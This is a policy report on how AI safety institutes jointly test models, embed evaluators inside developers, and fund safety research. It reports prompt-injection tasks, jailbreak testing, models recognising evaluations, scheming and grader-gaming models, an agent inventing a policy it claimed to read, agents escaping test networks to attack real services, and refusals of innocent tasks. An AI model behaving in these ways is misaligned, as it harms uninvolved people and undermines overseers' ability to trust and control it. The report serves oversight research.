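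All three teams ran the reading test correctly, but they put different amounts of effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. For a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the most informative, since a determined criminal would also work on the prompts. The basic instructions might be more realistic for testing how a product serves ordinary customers. A limit of 80 would therefore be nearly meaningless unless the law also specified how hard testers had to try.

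The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had supplied worked reasoning only in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

In February 2025, the institutes presented an exercise in Paris in which they had given two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, the same prompts in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Singapore ran the full set of prompts. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language judged it again. When the two judgments differed, the human one counted.

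*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. Most of these figures come from a single run and a small number of human reviewers, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

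The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. When they disagreed, the model had usually given a warning and then harmful help. One user asked whether a named man's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because of the detail. A fully automated test that repeatedly makes this error will make models look safer than they are.

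Human reviewers judge by local standards, which is a different weakness. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright did not work, because T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The same answer could be acceptable in one country and help someone break the law in another. Better software will therefore not settle some disagreements between institutes, because they will be about law or manners.

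The UK led a separate cybersecurity strand. It ran hacking tasks on Mistral Large, and Japan and South Korea translated some of the material. This time the teams agreed on prompts and software beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

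### Testing agents in nine languages

The Network published its third exercise on 17 July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise tested agents working with tools such as email or a web browser. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the largest the members had run. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools so that the agents could not cause real harm.

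Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others made a harmless request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks carried a risk that was easy to overlook, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

One of the two models behaved acceptably in about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35%. The best results in the February exercise were about 99%, but the models and tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. The pass rates were also low partly because Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, counted an agent's refusal of an innocent request as a failure and, in the tasks with an overlooked risk, its inability to work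 the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or bad at the task. Each model had only 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

Two other models served as judges and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. They were usually more lenient than the reviewers, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One task asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Some of the disagreements involved borderline cases on which human reviewers also disagreed with one another, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

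Some agents seemed to recognise that the situation was artificial. One created a false identity, filled in an application for a US social security number, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". An agent might behave better or worse when it believes a task is real, and testers cannot find out which by using obviously fake tools.

### Which settings change the result?

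In the cybersecurity strand of the July exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office measured how much an evaluator's choices affect the results. They ran two open-weight models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from another, Intercode. They then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance and hardly affected the other's, so a setting that suits one model may understate another's ability. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes, though a more capable model might have used the extra tokens better. The agents encountered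 faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores.

These results seem to conflict with the 2024 results, in which prompts moved a score by almost ten points. But the American team had worked on its prompt for that test, while the 2025 teams mostly added general advice to reason carefully. The hacking tests also used only two models, so prompting could still matter a great deal for other models.

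The number of attempts is a less obvious choice. One model solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and for the other model the figure was 57%. If an agent succeeds in a share p of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator could honestly report either number. The 20% figure is the relevant one for a company that wants reliable software, but 89% is a better guide to the danger from an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success.

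### Who took part, and who ran the models?

The United States was not among the nine participants in the July 2025 exercise, although it had helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis in the second. The published results do not explain its absence. It remained in the Network, since CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December, and the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench. But its absence weakens the Network's claim to a common method, because most leading developers are American and CAISI also tests unreleased models under its own arrangements with companies.

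Members also had different roles in the exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues used the published reports to work out what each institute did in the three exercises (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The institutes that led also ran the models. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than the other members' work, and that Canada and Kenya may have been content with their roles.

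This division of labour is efficient, and Kenya's tasks covered risks that the other members might have overlooked. However, an institute that annotates another's results does not check them independently. It can notice that a Kiswahili answer is harmful, but it can't find an error like Singapore's in 2024, which was discovered because three teams had each run the same test. The Network later arranged some independent runs. Australia and Japan repeated the February tests in Mandarin and Japanese, and France and South Korea ran their own variations in July.

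### Korea and Singapore build the same test twice

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by the Network as of October 2026, but two of its members, Singapore AISI and South Korea's institute, have run their own. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) presented results in January 2026. The two institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, when nobody was trying to trick them.

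The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that they kept these differences to see whether the findings would be affected. For the January results, each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models. A run was "fully safe" if the agent met every safety condition that applied.

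| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, closed | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| Large, open | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Small, open | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order but gave them very different scores. If a rule required an agent to be fully safe in at least half its runs, the large closed model would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software that connects a model to its tools. The two institutes seem to agree more easily on which model is safer than on whether a model is safe enough. However, the three models differed greatly in ability, which made their order easier to agree on.

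The exercise also separated safety from competence, which the July 2025 pass rates had mixed together. An agent that fails to send an email cannot leak a medical record in it, but that should not count as safe behavior. The institutes therefore excluded any safety condition that the agent never got far enough to trigger, and reported how often this happened. They excluded 82% of the conditions for the small model in Korea, so its remaining score is weak evidence of how it would handle data if it were more capable.

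The transcripts showed some behaviour that a pass rate would have hidden. One agent could not open the company's data-sharing policy. It said it had read the policy, but it made one up and followed that instead.

### Why did no developer fail?

None of these exercises produced a verdict on a developer. The Network said in February 2025 that its results did not indicate whether any system was unsafe or suitable for release. It named Llama in 2024, but those tests covered schoolwork and reading. It named Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in 2025 but did not disclose which had the weaker safeguards. In the later exercises, it identified the agents only by letter, such as "Model A".

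Anonymity was sensible while the methods were this unreliable. If Singapore had published its first mathematics score as an official finding, it would have understated the model's ability by more than six points because of its own software. But anonymity also removes most of the pressure on a developer. Customers and ministers cannot ask a company why its agent passed only 35% of the tests if they don't know which company it is. INPO's confidential ratings circulate among the nuclear industry's chief executives, but the Network has announced no such arrangement for developers. Vij and colleagues included lessons for developers in general, such as strengthening safeguards in languages other than English, but none for a specific company.

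### Eight points of consensus and a guide

In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed, in the UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they design or run it.
- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match elicitation to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
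- They should check quality at the design and results stages, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should make results robust and generalisable, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

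Much of this is ordinary scientific practice, and the list doesn't set a score above which a model should cause concern. But a shared commitment to these basic standards by ten members, including the United States, is still useful. An institute that published a score without the prompts or settings used would now be departing from a standard it had accepted.

The members left five questions open. They had not agreed whether evaluators need a "risk model", an account of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. Without one, a minister may learn that a model scored 83% but not know what harm it could cause. The members were also unsure what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it.

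Three members had proposed answers by July, when the Network met in Seoul. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Canada's institute favoured as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Singapore's explained how to build realistic tests of whole systems. France's advised evaluators to begin with the decision their work will inform and to ask which results would change it. The joint exercises had informed decisions about how to test, but no government had tied a decision about a model to their results.

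At the same meeting, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring, and its advice on comparability addresses the problem of 2024. Under the guide, evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. A fair test of the limit of each model's ability may require a different prompt for each.

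An evaluator who keeps rewriting a prompt until the score improves may end up with one that works only on those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for exploration, roughly 70% to 80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

This makes the final score less precise. A 200-question test might leave 50 questions for that score. If a model got 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way, and evaluators couldn't tell whether its true score was above a limit of 80%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with larger tests can hold back more questions.

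Evaluators should also record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. The host matters because two companies may run versions of the same model that differ in ability. The Network also warns that models may cheat, such as by looking up the answers online, and may behave differently when something suggests they are being tested. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

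With this guide, the three teams in 2024 would probably have found Singapore's software problem sooner. They would also have had to decide before the reading test whether to measure the model's best or ordinary performance. Their scores might still have differed, but readers could have seen why.

The guide does not cover how to interpret results, although shared interpretation was one of the Network's founding aims. It also excludes tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. These topics are central to judging the most capable systems, and Korea and Singapore got very different scores when they tested agents on the same scenarios. The members plan to work on agents next.

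## What would a body that assesses individual AI models need?

The joint exercises compared methods, so it hardly mattered which models the institutes used. A body that judged a named model would need both a sound method and access to the model before release, which the developer would have to grant. Its members would have to agree beforehand what question they were trying to answer and who would receive the results. They would also have to defend their findings, because a developer has good reason to dispute a bad result. The Network has not tried this, but two of its members came close in late 2024.

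### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its public release. The American and British institutes did this together for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then for OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by US AISI (now CAISI), describes the second test. The institutes had access to o1 for a limited time and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December. They published a summary on 18 December, almost two weeks after the release.

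The two teams ran separate but complementary tests. They asked the model questions, gave it tasks to do with software tools, and had specialists watch it work. The National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lent experts to the American team for the hacking tests, and health and homeland security officials helped with biology. A multinational body might struggle to borrow people from an intelligence agency.

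For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on four existing models, two from OpenAI and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, apprentice-level tasks (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

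o1 beat every other model on the American hacking challenges but did worse than at least one of them on the British hacking tasks. A difference of ten percentage points on the American test is only four challenges, and the institutes warned that small differences might be noise. They concluded that o1 was roughly level with the other models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could.

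That conclusion is a ranking, so a government can't tell from it whether o1 was safe to release. The ranking could have been the same if all five models had been dangerous, or if none had. The institutes had not agreed on a level of ability above which they would have objected.

The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The teams worked around this, but acknowledged that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations in general can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A body that had to declare a model safe would need an upper bound on what the model can do.

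Each institute also kept control of its own findings. The UK chose not to publish its biology results, so the published assessment of o1's biological abilities includes only the American results. With ten members instead of two, a joint report could have many such gaps.

These tests took place because the companies agreed to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary, that their quality varied, and that evaluators with no existing relationship with a company had limited access. CAISI has continued to test unreleased models under its own arrangements, but *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that CAISI and the leading private evaluators still lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

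### Risks that arise before there is a finished model

Even with more time, a test just before release may come too late, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. Apollo tests models for "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend.

A model may be writing code, running experiments and helping to train its successor inside the company months before its release. If it is misaligned, it could set up an unauthorised copy of itself or corrupt the next model during that time. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors everything its agents do and how staff react when they see something alarming. An evaluator can't learn about the monitoring or the staff by sending prompts to the model from outside.

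Models can also recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators should be able to examine a model's internal workings.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. It also cites work by Apollo on how signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear if the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently. Testing several versions saved during training might reveal these changes, which an assessor who saw only the final version would miss. These tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay the release.

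Apollo says testing finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to do the work it recommends. But the incident happened during training and evaluation, which supports its claim.

### Working inside the developer

The proposed remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. METR ran the first pilot in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

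METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to go through, and the AI tools they used for this cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. So even evaluators working on site may see much less than employees do.

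Charnock and colleagues divide the design of such assessments into seven questions. They recommend the more demanding answer to nearly all of them.

| Question | A lighter option | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | The model before release | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Documents from the developer | Systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
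| How long do they stay? | A fixed period | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses | They are always there, and investigate further after serious incidents or changes |
| What terms apply? | Access settled case by case | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | A statement that a review took place | A detailed report at least every quarter |
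| Where do serious concerns go? | No set procedure | A named senior employee, then the board |

The case for a continuous presence is that a developer's systems change constantly, so the findings of a three-week visit soon go out of date. Some American regulators already work this way. The nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the bank regulator has staff permanently on site at the largest banks. But continuous assessment takes many skilled people, and few organisations can do this work at all. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits as a stopgap, though a company that knows the date can tidy up beforehand. Surprise visits would prevent that, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and often an escort.

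They want evaluators to have enough access to combine all three sources of information, because each can expose gaps in the others. A document may describe a procedure that staff no longer follow. An engineer may know about a weakness that nobody has written down, which an evaluator can then test the system to check. The main drawback is that people may speak less freely when an evaluator is in the room or reading the company's internal messages.

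Developers worry most about their secrets. Having evaluators work on site may protect those secrets better than remote testing, because the developer does not have to send credentials or model files over the internet. The developer can also issue its own devices, log what evaluators do and stop them from taking copies away. Evaluators will still remember what they learned, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before they may join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners face a one-year ban on working for the banks they examined.

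An international body would face a harder version of this problem, because a government may regard a foreign evaluator as a security risk whatever the evaluator has signed. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with this by letting each state accept or reject individual inspectors. An AI body could copy that rule, but a government could use it to keep out the most capable people. A more realistic option might be a multinational team in which nationals of the host country handle the most sensitive material. The other members would have to trust those colleagues, but could question them about their methods.

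### Testing what the developer claims

An evaluator with access has a vast amount to look at and no obvious place to start. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. "Subversion" here means that a model tries to undermine its developer's methods for aligning or controlling it or its successors.

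- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

Evaluators would need different evidence for each claim. They would check the first against training records and training tasks. They could test the last by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch.

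The third claim is the easiest to disprove, because one clear attempt refutes it, and the hardest to confirm, because that requires nearly complete records. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts they studied at OpenAI. With a gap like that, assessors could conclude only that they found no attempt in the activity they could see.

This design would suit an international body because evaluators from different countries could agree on whether a specific claim is true without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is in general. It also puts the burden of making the case on the developer, who knows the system best. But a company that writes its own claims can write narrow ones. For example, it could truthfully claim that no agent tampered with the monitoring software even if some agents avoided it. The evaluators, or whoever sets their rules,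 therefore need a say in which claims a developer must make. Apollo's four claims also cover only scheming, so a government could not use them to judge whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the main objection to embedding evaluators in companies as a solution. An evaluator can spend a year inside a company, see everything and still run poor tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the new model scored better on tests that somebody built. The claim therefore depends on the quality of those tests.

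Developers have at least as much access to their models as any outsider will, and their own experience supports the objection. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus" that had learned to pursue high scores from its graders. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, although it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator who only reran Anthropic's tests would have got the same reassuring result.

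Apollo would probably accept most of this. It writes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry no weight in real decisions. The objection is a reason to be strict about how evaluators use their access. They could state in advance which results would count against the developer, and report how much of the system they examined. Otherwise, an embedded evaluation could be worse than none, because the public may take the evaluator's presence as proof that the company is safe.

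Outsiders cannot yet certify a model as safe, but they can provide what UK AISI describes as an independent check on companies' claims about capabilities and safety. An assessment body could deliver what it promised if it promised only this check.

### Who pays, and can evaluators be independent?

Evaluators need money, and the developers have most of it. If a developer pays an evaluator and can choose a different one next year, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Other ways of paying for access are not much better, because a developer may refuse further access to an evaluator that publishes something damaging. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group's newsletter, complains more broadly that evaluators depend on companies for access, timing and the terms of their confidentiality agreements, and that the two groups share much of their culture and staff.

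AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to answer such doubts with five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
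- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board.
- They should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
- They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' data.

Some signatories run or work for organisations that would carry out the evaluations, so they have a stake in demand for them. But the conditions would restrict those organisations' business as well as the developers'. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no such obvious stake.

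One of the first arrangements made after the letter shows how hard the independence condition is to apply. In November OpenAI chose four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks all four are good choices, but says that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that refuses such an offer evidently values its independence, but a reader of its findings would still want to know about the offer and any future one.

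Evaluators have some safeguards of their own against conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, for example, bars staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings. They advise against excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few people who understand the systems would be left. This argument is reasonable for individuals but much weaker for organisations, which can refuse other business from the companies they evaluate.

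An international body could solve part of the problem by collecting the money for evaluations itself. If governments paid, or if every developer paid a fixed contribution into a fund that no developer controlled, evaluators could write a harsh report without risking their next contract. The body could then also assign evaluators instead of leaving the choice to the company. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, but each developer hires its own auditor.

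### Who hears the findings, and does anyone have to act?

A developer has legitimate reasons to keep some findings private, since a detailed description of a security flaw could help an attacker. But it is also tempted to call embarrassing findings secret. The Forum and Charnock and colleagues propose much the same compromise, in which the developer may remove sensitive details within a set time, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator controls the rest of the text. However, intellectual property is one of the permitted grounds for removal, and almost everything about how a developer trains a model could count as intellectual property. A third party would have to settle disputes, and an international body could do this well.

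Actual terms have been looser. In the investigation after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Apollo's later agreement with the company, which Mowshowitz quotes, does not let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". These descriptions help readers see what information is missing, though they do not supply it.

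Some findings are too urgent to wait for a quarterly report. METR's published account of its pilot at Anthropic mentions no formal procedure for what would happen if the company declined to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues propose sending a concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if that person's response is inadequate. As the practice matures, the most serious unresolved cases would go to a government. The proposal doesn't specify how serious a finding must be to move up a level, and evaluators and developers would probably disagree about this when a finding needed urgent action.

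An international body would also have to decide which governments to tell. If evaluators found that an American model could disable another country's power grid, the American authorities could act on the finding, but the other country would be in danger. Telling every member would be fairest, but it would spread knowledge of the weakness, and developers might refuse to admit evaluators on those terms. A workable rule might be to tell the developer's home government everything, and to tell the other members that a serious problem exists and how they can protect themselves.

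None of these schemes obliges a developer to follow a recommendation. Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, a developer would have to publish which recommendations it accepts, with a timetable, and give reasons for rejecting the others. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Torchbearer Community, objects that even a perfectly reliable warning matters only if someone has to act on it. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would meet this objection by allowing safety institutes to pause a model's development. That power would also give developers a strong reason to hide problems from the institutes, so evaluators who want candour from a company's engineers may do better without it.

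Requiring developers to admit evaluators may be more important than requiring them to obey the evaluators. While participation is voluntary, companies that admit evaluators take on legal and reputational risks that the others avoid. Courts can sometimes order a company to hand over an outside investigator's report, as happened to Capital One after a data breach. If every developer had to admit evaluators, the careful ones would no longer be at a disadvantage, and governments would not need to give evaluators any authority over releases.

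### When outside tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, some tests that outsiders were running on advanced models affected people who weren't involved in the tests. OpenAI (2026) described two cases in August. Both involved hacking exercises with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off, which evaluators do to measure what a model is capable of.

UK AISI ran the first exercise and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but some used real accounts and services outside it. The institute counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving models from another developer. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the exercise began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

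In the other case, a testing company, Irregular, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website.

UK AISI said a possible contributing cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. But clearer instructions may not be enough. In October, the institute reported that when it replayed a scenario with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make attacks less frequent. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the original test "a severe form of dishonesty". OpenAI put more weight on the testing environments, and said it would review how it and its partners agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

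Responsibility in these cases was divided between the evaluator, which built the environment and ran the test, and the developer, which trained the model and agreed to supply it with weaker safeguards. The website's owner had not agreed to any of this. It seems reasonable to hold the evaluator responsible for containment, since only the evaluator controls the network, and the developer responsible for warning the evaluator about what the model is likely to try. Each needs information from the other to do its part. UK AISI discovered the activity on 28 July but told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, which is a long delay if another evaluator is about to run the same model in a similar set-up.

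Sharing tests among several institutes would divide responsibility further. In the British exercise, OpenAI's model reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view, so a fault in one company's test affected another's. Irregular's environment also produced related incidents with other developers' models. A joint body would therefore need to name one operator for each test, with the authority to shut it down without asking the other members. It would also need to agree in advance on who warns the developers and any outsiders affected, how quickly they do so, and who pays for the damage.

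## How could safety research be shared between countries and companies?

Joint research, unlike evaluation, aims to find better methods that any developer can use, such as safeguards that are harder to remove. The partners might agree only on what to study, or also contribute money and computing power, or even build a laboratory together. Each of these steps requires them to trust one another with more.

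### Agreeing on what to study

Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025 to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft. It drew on the Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and UK AISI. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds.

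*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting topics into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure harm, including how to make measurements repeatable and how to let auditors examine a model without making it easier to steal. Development covers building systems that behave as intended, including verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) and validation (checking whether the specification was right). A chatbot designed to always please the user might pass verification and still do harm. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

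Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part alongside researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Contributing as individuals probably made it easier for them to agree, but it meant their agreement did not bind their employers. The list is also long enough that nobody had to give up a preferred topic.

The 2026 edition followed a second meeting in May, with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes patching software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, both of which would help even if a dangerous model were already circulating. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

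*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. The science for dealing with sexual abuse images of children is fairly mature, and the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. A better research agenda would do little about such cases. It is more useful where nobody has a good method yet, such as for checking the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

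### The Alignment Project

Governments and companies can fund safety research together. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project to fund work on alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions and remain under human control). The fund began with over £15 million, and its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, two British research funding agencies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026, Australia's institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

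The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 funding applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60 projects, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and averaging about £450,000. Researchers could also apply for computing power, and the technology news site DIGIT reported at the launch that up to £5 million in cloud credits was available.

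The grants went well beyond the usual AI safety groups. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both using ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

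Funding from developers is less worrying here than in evaluation, because the grantees are not judging the donors' products. It could still steer research towards topics that suit the donors, and OpenAI alone supplied about a fifth of the total. The UK government also had a commercial motive. It said in its launch statement that solving alignment would remove a barrier to adoption and help preserve Britain's competitive edge in AI.

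The fund's size and continuity seem to be bigger problems. The whole fund is smaller than the cost of training a single leading model. In February the institute said applications for another round would open in the summer. But its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Research groups find it hard to hire people for several years when their funding may not be renewed. It is also too early to tell whether developers will use the results of the first projects.

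### How CERN and ITER work

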